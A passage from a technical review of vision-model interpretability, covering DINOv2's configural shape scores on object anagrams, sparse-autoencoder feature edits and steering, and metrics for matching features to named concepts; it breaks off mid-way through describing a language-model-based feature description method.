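The strongest evidence about configural shape in DINOv2 comes from an experiment in which the model cannot use local texture to find the answer. *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape perception* (Baker and Elder, 2022) describes an earlier, similar experiment with animal silhouettes. Baker and Elder cut each silhouette across the middle and flipped the lower half, which disrupts the overall shape but keeps the local outline. This method doesn't work for symmetrical shapes, and a silhouette leaves out most of what a photograph shows.

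Doshi and colleagues used *object anagrams* instead. Each anagram consists of 16 square tiles that show one animal in one arrangement and a different animal in another, such as a wolf and an elephant. To make one, they adapted a diffusion model, a program that turns random noise into a picture by removing a little noise at a time. Each step went as follows:

1. The model estimates which noise to remove to make the picture look more like a wolf.
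2. The program rearranges the tiles, and the model estimates which noise to remove to make the new arrangement look more like an elephant.
3. The program moves the second estimate's tiles back to their original places, adds the two estimates and removes noise accordingly.

The prompts asked for paintings in a simple black paint texture on a grey background. The nine categories were bear, bunny, cat, elephant, frog, lizard, tiger, turtle and wolf.

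A model gets credit for an anagram only if it names both animals. For $N$ pairs of pictures $x^{(1)}, x^{(2)}$ with correct labels $y^{(1)}, y^{(2)}$, the *Configural Shape Score* (CSS) of a classifier $f$ is

$$\text{CSS}(f) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[f(x_i^{(1)}) = y_i^{(1)} \text{ and } f(x_i^{(2)}) = y_i^{(2)}\right]$$

A classifier that uses only which tiles are present, not where they are, must give both pictures the same answer, because they contain the same tiles. The correct labels differ, so at least one answer is wrong and the classifier scores 0. It could still label half of the individual pictures correctly, which is why the score requires both answers to be right. Random guessing scores slightly higher, because it gets both right with probability 1/9 × 1/9 = 1/81, or 1.2%. Weakening a model's texture recognition can raise its shape bias, but can't by itself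 raise this score.

The tiles do not match perfectly, because the researchers cropped each picture from 256 to 224 pixels, so a tile loses a strip when it lies at the edge but not in the middle. Rearranging the tiles also creates new patterns along the seams, which might help the model identify the animal.

BagNets are a useful check on both problems. These CNNs process images only in small windows of 9, 17 or 33 pixels, so they can use seams and cropped edges but not the overall arrangement. The best of the three reached 61.28% on ImageNet but only 5.5% on the anagrams, so local clues of this size are evidently not enough to classify them.

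### Scores and their uncertainty

The test set has 72 pairs, or 144 pictures. The figure of 72 matches the number of ordered pairs of different animals from a set of nine (9 × 8) and fits the published percentages, since 61.11% is 44 out of 72. The 95% intervals in the table use Wilson's method and treat the 72 pairs as independent.

| Model | Pairs correct | Score (%) | 95% interval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
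| SigLIP ViT-B/16, trained with captions | 56 | 77.78 | 67–86 |
| DINOv2-B/14 | 44 | 61.11 | 50–72 |
| ViT-B/16, trained with labels | 17 | 23.61 | 15–35 |
| ResNet-50, trained with labels | 12 | 16.67 | 10–27 |
| BagNet-33 | 4 | 5.5 | 2–13 |
| Random guessing (expected) | 0.9 | 1.2 | |

The gap between DINOv2-B and the label-trained ViT is 37.5 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 15, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. DINOv2 scores 17 points below SigLIP, with a similar margin, so that difference is less certain. The real uncertainty is somewhat larger than these margins because all the pairs draw on the same nine animals. If the diffusion model draws lizards badly, for example, 16 of the 72 pairs are affected.

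Doshi and colleagues later repeated the test with 1,440 pairs. Across the 86 models, the new scores had a correlation of 0.99 with the old ones. The ranking is therefore reliable for anagrams made this way, although a larger set doesn't remove biases from the method.

People also took the test. They saw each picture for 750 milliseconds, followed by random noise, and then chose from nine icons. The paper plots the human score as a line in a chart without giving the number. The best models were versions of DINOv2, SigLIP and EVA-CLIP, another model trained with captions, and the paper describes them as approaching the human score.

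High ImageNet accuracy does not guarantee a high CSS. The label-trained ViT and SigLIP were almost equally accurate on ImageNet (76.35% and 74.96%), but SigLIP solved more than three times as many anagrams. The correlation between CSS and the corrected version of shape bias was 0.64. Training on altered textures, training against adversarial examples, and keeping only the strongest activations in each layer all raise shape bias, but they had little or no effect on CSS. This supports the objection to the cue-conflict test, because the networks came to prefer shape without getting much better at using the arrangement of parts.

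### Limiting how far each patch can attend

In a ViT, attention is the only step that moves information between patches. Doshi and colleagues restricted attention in one layer of DINOv2-B at a time to find out where the model combines distant parts. Each patch could attend only to patches within one or two steps, counted along rows and columns, in the "attend inside" condition, and only to patches farther away in the "attend outside" condition. The class token could always attend to everything.

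Two steps in DINOv2-B cover an area up to five patches (70 pixels) wide. A tile is 64 pixels wide, so "attend inside" confines each patch to roughly the area of one tile.

This restriction lowered the anagram score sharply when applied to a layer in the middle of the network, but much less when applied to one near the beginning or end. The similarity between the altered class token and the original followed the same pattern. "Attend outside" had little or no effect in any layer. Restricting attention to nearby patches had less effect in the label-trained ViT.

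The U shape could partly reflect the network's ability to recover, since later layers can still combine distant parts if an early layer can't. The researchers therefore restricted all layers before or after a chosen point, in DINOv2 models of all four sizes. The final class token again changed most across the middle layers. A later conference abstract, *When Models See Wholes* (Doshi, Fel and colleagues, 2026), adds that high-scoring models preserve the spatial relations between patches into deeper layers. That would give the middle layers the information needed to combine parts by position.

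Doshi and colleagues conclude that attention beyond two patches is necessary and sufficient for the score. Their experiment supports necessity better than sufficiency, because when they blocked nearby attention in one layer, the other eleven could still use it. Local interactions may therefore matter more than the result suggests.

The two conditions also remove very different amounts of information. A patch has at most 13 patches within two steps, including itself, so "attend inside" blocks at least 243 of the 256 patches, while "attend outside" blocks at most 13. A fairer comparison would let each patch attend to 13 randomly chosen distant patches. If the score stayed high, the important factor would be distance rather than the number of patches.

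### What else could explain DINOv2's score

DINOv2-B and the label-trained ViT-B/16 are similar in size but differ in several ways besides their training objective. DINOv2's training set is about a hundred times as large as the usual ImageNet training set, and its patches are smaller. DINOv2-B was also trained to imitate the largest DINOv2 model, so its score may partly reflect abilities that only a much larger model could have learned directly.

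Doshi and colleagues attribute the high scores mainly to training objectives that, like DINOv2's, make a model's output for part of an image consistent with its output for the whole. Sunagad and colleagues got a poor result with one large crop and eight small ones, which makes this explanation less convincing. They tested a different task, matching object parts, but nobody has shown that such an objective is enough to score well on anagrams either.

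Architecture also affects the score. A label-trained ViT-B/16 scored 51.38% with rotary position encoding, which gives the attention mechanism the distance and direction between patches. The standard version scored 23.61%. This gain of 20 pairs, made without self-supervision, is not far below DINOv2's advantage of 27 pairs.

Another concern is that a network could fail the anagrams because it handles black paint on a grey background badly. DINOv2 may have an advantage here, since its training images may include many more drawings and paintings than ImageNet does. Doshi and colleagues reply that even low-scoring models could classify single anagram pictures. A stricter control would be to test every model on ordinary paintings of the same nine animals in the same style, then compare how far each model's score drops from those paintings to the anagrams.

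The models also classified the pictures in different ways, which could account for some of the gap between SigLIP and DINOv2. DINOv2 used a classifier trained on ImageNet labels, so its score measures self-supervised features combined with a supervised readout. SigLIP compared each picture with written category names. For models with an ImageNet classifier, each animal's score was the highest among its ImageNet classes. Lizards have eleven such classes and frogs have only three, which may favour lizards.

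The researchers also compared the models' internal vectors without using the classifier. They did this for pictures with the same tiles but different animals, and for pictures of the same animal made from different tiles. Among the DINOv2 models, those with higher anagram scores also gave more similar vectors to pictures of the same animal (a correlation of 0.94). This suggests that DINOv2's own representation depends on the arrangement of the tiles, and that the classifier is not responsible for the whole result.

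That leaves open whether self-supervision is the cause. The 86 models included neither DINOv3 nor a DINOv2-sized network trained with labels on DINOv2's images. To separate the effect of the objective from that of the data, researchers could train one architecture on the same images with each objective and test the resulting models on anagrams.

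## Experiments that change a feature and watch the output

Researchers named most of the atoms described so far by looking at the pictures that activate them. But an atom that is active on every photograph of a beach may play no part in how the model recognises beaches. It may respond to the bright light instead of the sand, and even if it responds to sand, the later layers may not use it. To test whether a model uses an atom, researchers keep the photograph the same, change the atom's coefficient inside the network and check whether the output changes.

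*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) tests whether the atoms that correlate with an outcome in language models are the ones the models use to produce it. The study removed atoms one at a time and compared the effect on the output with three predictions. Two used the output's gradient, which follows the network's own computation. One of these took the gradient for the prompt being tested, and the other took an average over similar prompts. The third prediction came from a probe fitted to how the atom and the outcome vary together. In four sets of results, the predictions from each prompt's own gradient had correlations of 0.57 to 0.97 with the real effects, compared with −0.05 to 0.42 for the probe's predictions.

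### The edit, step by step

Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, edit an activation $x$ as follows:

1. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) encodes $x$ as coefficients $z$ and decodes them into the reconstruction $\hat x$.
2. The program stores the reconstruction error $e = x - \hat x$.
3. The researcher raises or lowers one coefficient $z_k$, or sets it to zero.
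4. The decoder turns the changed coefficients into $\hat x'$.
5. The program adds the error back, which gives $x' = \hat x' + e$.
6. The remaining layers and a task head process $x'$, and the researcher compares the result with the original output.

Because of step 5, everything except the edited atom cancels:

$$x' = x + (z'_k - z_k)\,w_k$$

Without this step, even an edit that changed no coefficient would replace $x$ with $\hat x$ and lose any information the dictionary doesn't capture. Varma and colleagues' experiment on register tokens may have had this problem.

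A good experiment also repeats the edit on a control atom that is about equally active, because any disturbance of that size might change the output. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) includes such a control for language models. On one task, removing nine selected atoms cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine random atoms of similar activity left it at 93.6% on average.

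### One removal in numbers

A linear head gives each label the score $s = v \cdot x + b$, where $v$ holds the label's weights. Removing an atom with coefficient $z$ turns $x$ into $x - zw$, so the score changes by

$$\Delta s = -z\,(w \cdot v)$$

Suppose an atom has $z = 5$ on a patch of beach:

| Label | Score before | $w \cdot v$ | Change | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sand | 9 | 1.2 | −6 | 3 |
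| Earth | 6 | 0.2 | −1 | 5 |
| Water | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Sky | 1 | −0.1 | +0.5 | 1.5 |

The predicted label changes from sand to earth. A control atom with the same coefficient and a product of 0.1 with every label would lower every score by 0.5, leaving the label unchanged.

A random direction is a weak control. In 768 dimensions, two random vectors of length 1 typically have a dot product of about 0.04 in magnitude, so changing a patch along a random direction barely affects any label. Another atom that is active on the same patch, such as one that responds to the horizon, is a fairer control.

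In this example, the head's weights determine the result in advance, so editing the input of a linear head tests only the head. To learn about the model, researchers have to make the edit earlier, so that some of the model's own layers process it.

### Birds in CLIP, scenes in DINOv2

Stevens and colleagues trained SAEs with 24,576 atoms on layer 11 of 12 in CLIP and in DINOv2-B. For CLIP, they added a linear classifier for 200 bird species, which was 79.9% accurate. For DINOv2, they trained a linear head to label each patch with one of 151 ADE20K classes. Its segmentation score was 35.1, well below the high forties that Oquab and colleagues reported, but sufficient for testing edits.

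To find an atom, the researchers selected part of a photograph, such as a blue jay's wing, and looked at galleries for the atoms most active there. Then they suppressed one atom and ran the head again. They labelled the atoms in the table themselves.

| Model | Suppressed atom | Prediction before | Prediction after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Blue feathers | Blue jay | Clark's nutcracker |
| CLIP | Yellow feathers | Tropical kingbird | Gray kingbird |
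| CLIP | Black necklace | Canada warbler | Wilson's warbler |
| CLIP | Red feathers | Purple finch | Field sparrow |
| DINOv2 | Sand | Sand | Earth and water |
| DINOv2 | Painting | Painting | Painting gone |
| DINOv2 | Toilet | Toilet | Toilet gone |
| DINOv2 | Bed | Bed | Pillow and table |
| DINOv2 | Car | Cars and a van | All vehicles gone |

The new bird species make sense, since a gray kingbird, for instance, resembles a tropical kingbird without the yellow chest. But a similar species may already have been the classifier's second-ranked prediction, and many other disturbances would then have produced the same result. Suppressing other active atoms in the same photograph would show whether the effect is specific to the yellow-feather atom. The last row suggests that "car" is too narrow a label, since the van disappeared as well.

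These nine cases show that such edits can work, but not how often they do. Stevens and colleagues chose the cases by hand with an interactive tool and report no success rate or results for a control atom.

They also conclude that the atoms act independently, because suppressing each atom on every patch hardly changed the labels elsewhere. If suppressing an atom means setting its coefficient to zero, this is weak evidence. The edit doesn't change a patch of sky where the sand atom's coefficient is already zero, so only attention in the last layer can affect its label. A harder test would use patches that show two things, such as a towel half covered in sand.

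Stevens and colleagues also compared the two models without editing anything. One CLIP atom was active on pictures of Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern of Copacabana, but not on Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag. The closest DINOv2 atom was also active on the Brazilian pictures, but the ImageNet photographs that activated it most showed lamps. Another CLIP atom was active on both photographs and cartoons of crashes, and they found no DINOv2 atom that was. They attribute the difference to CLIP's training on captions. This is plausible, but DINOv2 may still have a feature that is missing from one dictionary, since training another dictionary can produce quite different atoms.

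### How often an edit works

*Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) reports that 1,322 of 12,000 atoms from layer 11 (11%) passed the study's threshold for steerability, and about 100 of these were "perfectly" steerable. In a separate comparison, steering atoms worked much better than steering single neurons, giving access to about 550 words from a vocabulary of 5,000 rather than about 50.

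*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) tests whether the effects of removing atoms in DINOv2 carry over to dictionaries trained from other random seeds. The atoms that passed account for very little of the model's activity. At layer 6, only 7 to 12 atoms passed in each of five training runs, and together they reconstructed 0.3% to 0.6% of the layer's variance. At layer 11, with a dictionary half as wide, 70 to 79 passed, but they also reconstructed only about 0.6%.

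*Beyond Interpretability* (2025) amplifies all the active atoms instead of choosing one. It multiplies every active coefficient of the class token by $\gamma$ and subtracts the unamplified reconstruction, which leaves the steering direction $(\gamma - 1)\sum_i z_i w_i$. This can steer a model without labels, but it provides no evidence about any one atom because they are all amplified together.

### Effects spread over many atoms

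The edited pictures by Gu and colleagues concern DINOv3 and SigLIP 2, not DINOv2. Their work on class-token atoms also measures how an effect spreads over the patch atoms of the layer before. For a class-token atom with activation $y$, let $g_p$ be the gradient of $y$ with respect to patch token $p$. Patch atom $k$ then gets the score

$$\sigma_k = \sum_p \left|\,z_{p,k}\,(g_p \cdot w_k)\,\right|$$

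This is the product from the beach example, with the gradient in place of the head's weights. Changing the highest-scoring patch atoms in DINOv3 moved the class-token atom by 7.70 on average, 33 times the 0.23 for random active atoms. The high-scoring atoms were also more active, so the edits to them were about four times as large. Relative to the size of the edit, their effect was still about ten times that of the random atoms. These effects were measured in the model's own class token, with no classifier involved.

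Gu and colleagues then steered 128 class-token atoms, on five bird photographs each, by combining many patch atoms. As a baseline, they moved the patches directly along the gradient. The combination changed the target more selectively than the baseline only with at least 32 patch atoms, and in one example the effect levelled off at about 128. Removing a single atom can therefore leave the output unchanged even when the model uses that atom. For example, if two atoms each add 3 to the score for sand, and sand leads the next label by 4, removing either one doesn't change the label.

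For all three class-token atoms that they break down in pictures, the same patch atom ranked first. They identify it with the "Elsewhere" atoms of *Into the Rabbit Hull*. It was still active on the object, though less than on the background, which makes it harder to read as "the object is not in this patch".

### Edits outside the normal range

An edit can also produce an activation that no photograph would, and the model's response to it may be a poor guide to normal behaviour. Gu and colleagues' comparison with the gradient baseline shows how this happens. They measured the class-token atom directly after each edit, then turned the edited patches into a picture, passed it through DINOv3 and measured the atom again. They expressed the size of each edit relative to the combined length of all the patch tokens.

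| Edit | Size | Change inside the model | Change after the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient direction | 1% | 180.9 | 28.7 |
| 256 patch atoms | 1% | 50.7 | 12.6 |
| Gradient direction | 3% | 342.5 | −18.5 |
| 256 patch atoms | 3% | 99.8 | 33.9 |

The gradient looks like the better method if we measure only the change inside the model, but at 3% its picture had collapsed into strong colour shifts and the response had the wrong sign. The gradient edit resembles an adversarial example, growing to 38 times its original size by the end of the last layer, while the edit with 256 atoms grew less than fourfold.

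Edits along atom directions seem safer, but very strong ones also changed unrelated atoms. For single patch atoms, the response rose steadily with edit strength in only 63.1% of cases. A simple precaution is to try several strengths and distrust any effect that appears only at the largest.

### Descriptions from a steered model

Instead of relying on a person to interpret a picture, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, use a language model that already receives its visual input from the encoder under study. They give the encoder a blank white image, add one atom's vector $w_k$ to every patch at a chosen strength, and ask the language model to describe the image. They tested the encoders of Gemma 3 and InternVL3, with 8,192 atoms per dictionary. The method does not apply directly to DINOv2, which comes without a language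 model that takes its tokens as input.

For comparison, the language model described each atom from the five photographs that activated it most, with the inactive patches hidden. A hybrid method used the same photographs while steering the encoder. The researchers scored the descriptions on four measures, two of which appear in the table. They used a segmentation model to outline what the description named and measured the overlap with the atom's active patches. They also generated pictures from the description and estimated how often such a picture activates the atom more than a random photograph does, where chance is 50%. The results below are for 1,000 atoms from the middle layer of Gemma 3's encoder.

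| Basis of the description | Overlap | Generated picture wins (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Blank image, random direction | 0.149 | 43.9 |
| Blank image, wrong atom | 0.138 | 44.8 |
| Blank image, correct atom | 0.204 | 69.1 |
| Five photographs | 0.206 | 74.0 |
| Five photographs, correct atom | 0.209 | 80.6 |

The first two rows are the controls that Stevens and colleagues' examples lack. They matter because a language model may describe something even when nothing is there. Given the blank image without steering, the largest Gemma 3 model described a stylised bird in flight, while the two smaller ones correctly described a white space. Steering clearly adds information about the atom, but on its own it does slightly worse than photographs.

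Steering on a blank image avoids the distracting content of photographs. In one example, the language model described a bird on a flowering branch when given the photographs, and dense, thin branches with berries when steered. Ferrando and colleagues examined the 300 InternVL3 atoms for which the two methods' overlap scores differed most. Steering produced a description of a background and the photographs a description of an animal in 19 cases when patches of the photographs were hidden, and in 125 when heatmaps were drawn on the photographs instead. These atoms were picked because the methods disagreed, so the mistake is probably less common among atoms in general.

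They also searched the descriptions for depth and perspective, because Thasarathan and colleagues had identified such features as unique to DINOv2, and found that Gemma 3's encoder, a version of SigLIP, has one atom for blurred backgrounds and another for converging lines. They call this evidence anecdotal, but it weakens the case that a model must be trained without captions to learn depth cues.

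Some of the information from an intervention can also be lost when it is reduced to a short description. Gu and colleagues tested this on 200 DINOv3 atoms, using a language model to predict which of two photographs would activate an atom more. The model was right 72.9% of the time when it was given the photographs and edited pictures, but 67.1% when it was given only a sentence written from them.

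### Later layers and borrowed heads

If an edit doesn't change the output, later layers may have compensated for it. They can recover the missing information from other patches, as they may have done when Doshi and colleagues restricted attention in a single early layer of DINOv2. After an edit at layer 6 of DINOv2-B, six more layers can do this. Comparing the edited and original activations after each layer would show whether the difference shrinks along the way or was too small to matter from the start.

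Only one layer can compensate for Stevens and colleagues' edits, but this also means the edits test very little of DINOv2's own processing. Stevens and colleagues also trained the segmentation head themselves, so the result shows that the head relies on the sand atom, not that DINOv2 does. The same limitation applies to the probes that Fel and colleagues used to rank atoms.

A more direct test would use the projection-head scores that DINOv2 learned to match across crops of a photograph. Researchers could reduce the activation of a stripe atom in an early layer for one crop of a zebra and measure how far that crop's scores move away from those of another crop. If the scores moved much further than after the same edit to a control atom, the stripe atom would matter for the task DINOv2 was trained on.

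## How well features match concepts that people name

Stevens and colleagues chose the name "sand" for one of their atoms by looking at photographs. Checking such a name involves three separate questions. Does the feature have a single meaning? Can a person or a program put that meaning into words? Does it match an entry on a list of concepts that someone prepared beforehand? The answers can differ, as these made-up features show:

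| The feature is active on | One meaning | Can be stated | Matches a list of bird attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Striped breasts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tennis matches | Yes | Yes | No |
| Striped breasts and piano keys | No | Yes | Yes, on photographs of birds |
| A look that people recognise but cannot describe | Yes | No | No |

Testing on bird photographs alone cannot show that the feature that responds to birds also responds to piano keys. Most published scores address only one of the three questions, so a feature can do well on one score and badly on another without contradiction.

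### Network Dissection

In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues made the first large comparison between the units of vision networks and annotated concepts. They built a dataset called Broden by merging several in which people had marked objects, parts, materials, textures and scenes, mostly pixel by pixel. A program added the names of colours, bringing the total to 1,197 concepts, each with an English name. Broden's texture examples come from DTD, which Oquab and colleagues later used to select some of DINOv2's training images, so DINOv2 might have an advantage on textures.

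For each unit $k$, the method finds the activation level that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all image positions. The positions above this level form the region $M_k$, which the method compares with the annotated region $L_c$ of each concept $c$:

$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum |M_k \cap L_c|}{\sum |M_k \cup L_c|}$$

IoU stands for "intersection over union", and the sums run over the images. A unit counts as a detector for its best-scoring concept if the score exceeds 0.04.

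The threshold for counting a unit as a concept detector is low. Suppose a unit marks 1,000 pixels, "grass" covers 2,000, and they share 120. The score is 120/2,880, or 0.042, so the unit counts as a grass detector even though 88% of the pixels it marks show something else. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises the threshold as surprisingly low and unexplained. It adds that only a small fraction of units passed even in the best network, and that only about a quarter of the concepts found a matching unit. The scores are low partly because each unit marks a fixed 0.5% of pixels. A concept that covers 10% of the pixels therefore cannot score above about 0.05, even if every pixel the unit marks shows that concept. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks.

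People also judged whether the labels chosen by the Network Dissection program described the image regions that activate a unit. For AlexNet, an early convolutional network, they accepted 71% of the program's labels in the last convolutional layer and 37% in the first. For the same layers, they accepted 91% and 82% of labels that other people had written. Broden, the program's dataset of labelled images, had too few colours and textures to describe most units in the early layers. For one unit in a middle layer, a person wrote "horizontal lines" and the program chose "crosswalk".

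Another experiment randomly rotated the 256 units of a layer, which keeps all the information but changes what each unit represents. Individual units then detected 80% fewer distinct concepts. A poor match may therefore mean that the researchers examined the wrong directions, which is a reason to look at dictionary atoms as well as neurons.

The study included self-supervised versions of AlexNet, trained on tasks such as solving image puzzles or adding colour to grey pictures. These networks had many texture detectors and few object detectors. Their training had little in common with DINOv2's, so this result is weak evidence about DINOv2's features.

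### Scoring whether a feature has one meaning

The Monosemanticity Score addresses only the first question. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, introduced it to compare CLIP's neurons with SAE atoms trained on CLIP. Let $\tilde a_n$ be a unit's activation on photograph $n$, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let $s_{nm}$ be the cosine similarity that a separate image encoder gives to photographs $n$ and $m$. For $N$ photographs, the published formula is

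$$\text{MS} = \frac{1}{N(N-1)} \sum_{n \neq m} \tilde a_n\, \tilde a_m\, s_{nm}$$

As printed, this depends heavily on how often a unit is active. A unit fully active on 1% of the photographs, with an average similarity of 0.9 between them, would score about 0.01² × 0.9 = 0.00009. A unit active on half of all photographs, with a similarity of only 0.1, would score 0.025. But Pach and colleagues report a score of 0.9 for a unit that responds to close-ups of koalas, which make up a tiny share of ImageNet. They can only have obtained that value by dividing by the total weight:

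$$\text{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n \neq m} \tilde a_n\, \tilde a_m\, s_{nm}}{\sum_{n \neq m} \tilde a_n\, \tilde a_m}$$

This version gives 0.9 to the koala-like unit in the example and 0.1 to the other. It also fits their description of the score as a weighted average.

To check the score against human judgment, 71 people answered 1,000 questions between them. Each question showed the 16 photographs that activate one unit most strongly beside the 16 for another, and asked which set had photographs that looked more alike and focused on the same thing. Three people answered each question, and the majority agreed with the score 79.0% of the time. Agreement was only 55.7% when the two units' scores differed by less than 0.1, but 93.5% when they differed by 0.8 to 0.9. The score can therefore be used to distinguish a clear feature from a muddled one, but small differences in score mean little.

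By this measure, the best neuron in each CLIP layer scored 0.01, while the best atom in a dictionary of the same width scored between 0.57 and 0.86. Sparser dictionaries scored higher but reconstructed the activations less well.

The score can underrate texture features because it compares whole photographs. A feature for stripes might be active on zebras, shirts and deckchairs, which look quite different as pictures. Pach and colleagues mostly used DINOv2 to compute the similarities, which is reasonable for scoring CLIP but circular for scoring DINOv2's own class-token atoms. Such an atom is active on photographs whose class tokens share a direction, which already raises their cosine similarity, so scoring DINOv2 fairly requires a different encoder.

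### Matching sets of atoms to annotated attributes

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries of 128 to 4,096 atoms on the class tokens of CLIP and the small version of DINOv2. They then tested whether the atoms match concepts on two prepared lists. One list had 312 attributes, such as "striped breast", from the CUB bird photographs. The other had the 80 object categories of COCO, a collection of images of everyday scenes.

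The simplest method gives each attribute the single atom that fits it best. Splitting can spread an attribute over several atoms, however, so they also searched for small sets. They measured fit with the $F_\beta$ score:

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,PR}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

Precision $P$ is the share of photographs activating the atom that show the attribute. Recall $R$ is the share of photographs showing the attribute that activate the atom. With $\beta = 1$ the two count equally, and with $\beta = 0.5$ precision counts more. Their algorithm, *Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit*, works as follows:

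1. Treat each atom as on if its coefficient is above zero and off otherwise.
2. Pick the atom with the highest $F_{0.5}$ for the attribute.
3. Remove the photographs that this atom accounts for from the target.
4. Pick the atom that best fits the remaining target.
5. Count the set as on whenever any of its atoms is on, and keep the new atom only if this raises the set's $F_1$.
6. Repeat until $F_1$ stops rising or the set has three atoms.

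Suppose photographs 1 to 4 out of eight show a striped breast, and the dictionary has three atoms:

| Atom | On for photographs | $F_1$ | $F_{0.5}$ at the start | $F_{0.5}$ after choosing B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.38 |
| B | 1, 2 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0 |
| C | 3, 4, 8 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.71 |

Matching single atoms by $F_1$ would choose A. The pursuit starts with B, which has no false alarms, and leaves photographs 3 and 4 as the target. It then adds C. Together, B and C are on for photographs 1, 2, 3, 4 and 8, which gives an $F_1$ of 0.89. The overall match score is the average $F_1$ over all attributes. (The paper's equation for this score prints "and" where the algorithm uses "or".)

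A high $F_1$ can arise by chance. If 60% of the birds have black eyes, an atom that is always on scores 0.75 for that attribute. A larger dictionary is also more likely to contain an atom that matches an attribute by chance, and the scores of untrained dictionaries rose steadily with size. Klotz and colleagues therefore subtract the score of an untrained dictionary of the same size, to measure what training the dictionary adds. The untrained dictionary has random weights but still receives real embeddings, so its score includes some information from the vision model.

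Trained dictionaries matched the annotations clearly better than untrained ones or random activations. The Monosemanticity Score, averaged over all atoms, was nearly the same for all three. Klotz and colleagues acknowledge that the score was not designed to rate a whole dictionary.

They also trained a linear probe for each attribute on the original embeddings. For CLIP and birds, every type of dictionary scored well below the probes, so the embeddings contain information about the attributes that small sets of atoms do not isolate. However, the comparison favours the probes, because training with labels can fit any direction and also sets the threshold, whereas an atom counts as on at any value above zero. Training a probe on the atoms' coefficients would help to show where the information is lost. If it did as well as the original probe, the coefficients would still contain the information,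 but spread over too many atoms for a small set to capture.

### Changing one attribute in the photograph

An atom can also match a concept because it responds to something that often appears with it. In one dictionary, the four photographs that most strongly activated the atom matched to "sports ball" were all related to tennis, and one had no visible ball. To test whether atoms respond to the attribute itself, Klotz and colleagues edited photographs with Flux2, an image generator. In 2,933 pairs of images, they swapped one attribute of a bird for another, such as a plain breast for a spotted one. In 2,534 pairs, they removed an object from an everyday scene. These edits show what activates an atom but not whether later layers use it, which the edits to atoms in the previous section tested.

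For each pair, the researchers checked whether the set of atoms matched to the added attribute switched on ($\delta = 1$), switched off ($\delta = -1$) or stayed the same ($\delta = 0$). They did the same for the removed attribute and averaged over all pairs:

$$\text{TAPAScore} = \Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}}$$

Suppose that the bird's breast changes from plain to spotted in 100 image pairs, and the "spotted" atoms switch on 40 times and off 5 times, so $\Delta_{\text{add}} = 0.35$. If the "plain" atoms switch off 30 times and on 10 times, then $\Delta_{\text{rem}} = -0.20$ and the score is $0.35 - (-0.20) = 0.55$. The highest possible score is 2 for the birds and 1 for the scenes, because nothing is added to the scenes.

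Untrained dictionaries and random activations scored close to zero, so the test detects something that training creates. Its main weakness is that some edits were faulty. When the researchers rechecked a sample of bird pairs that their automatic filter had passed, they rejected 10.7%. The atom sets for attributes that should have stayed the same switched on or off 21% of the time for birds and 12% for scenes. Klotz and colleagues regard these rates as low, though the rate for birds is about one in five. The published figures do not show how much of this switching came from faulty edits and how much from unselective atoms.

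With CLIP, bigger dictionaries did not always give better atoms. As TopK dictionaries for birds grew, their match scores rose up to 2,048 atoms, but their response to edits peaked early and then fell sharply. For everyday scenes, three of the four dictionary types also responded less well to edits at the largest sizes. Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate sizes. Some of the decline on birds may come from CUB's small training set of about 6,000 photographs, since the reconstructions of two dictionary types got worse as those dictionaries grew.

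### The results for DINOv2

On DINOv2, single atoms matched bird attributes poorly at every dictionary size, and sets of up to three did much better. The advantage of sets was larger than for CLIP. The effect of size depended on the type of dictionary:

| Dictionary for DINOv2, birds | Match with attributes | Response to edited photographs |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | Best at 512 atoms, then falls | Fairly stable at all sizes |
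| Matryoshka | Best at 256, drops at 512, partly recovers | Best at the largest sizes |
| TopK | Rises up to 2,048 | Best at 256 to 512, then falls |
| JumpReLU | Rises up to 4,096, where it is the best of the four | Best at 256 to 512, then falls moderately |

On everyday scenes, the match scores followed a similar pattern to CLIP's, and the response to edits declined only slightly with the largest dictionaries. The evidence for preferring medium-sized dictionaries is therefore weaker for DINOv2 than for CLIP. The largest dictionary in this study has only 4,096 atoms, so the results don't show how well Fel and colleagues' 32,000-atom dictionary would match named concepts.

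The TopK and JumpReLU dictionaries reached slightly higher match scores on DINOv2's bird embeddings than on CLIP's, even though the CLIP model was much larger and had learned from captions. The BatchTopK and Matryoshka dictionaries did worse on DINOv2 than on CLIP. These results give no evidence that a model needs captions for its atoms to match named bird attributes. But the dictionaries used only class tokens, not the patch tokens where Fel and colleagues found border and depth atoms.

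### Having a language model describe the atom

Chiaburu and colleagues tested whether a program can state a feature's meaning well enough to predict its activity. The method originated in research on language models, and they adapted it to images in five steps:

1. Train an SAE on the patch tokens of a vision model.
2. Divide each photograph into a 4-by-4 grid and have LLaVA, a model that describes images, write a caption for each cell.
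3. Give a language model from the Gemma family the captions and activations for five photographs that strongly activate an atom, and ask it for a one-sentence description.
4. Give it the description and the captions for five more such photographs and five random ones, and ask it to predict the activation in each cell.
5. Compute the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

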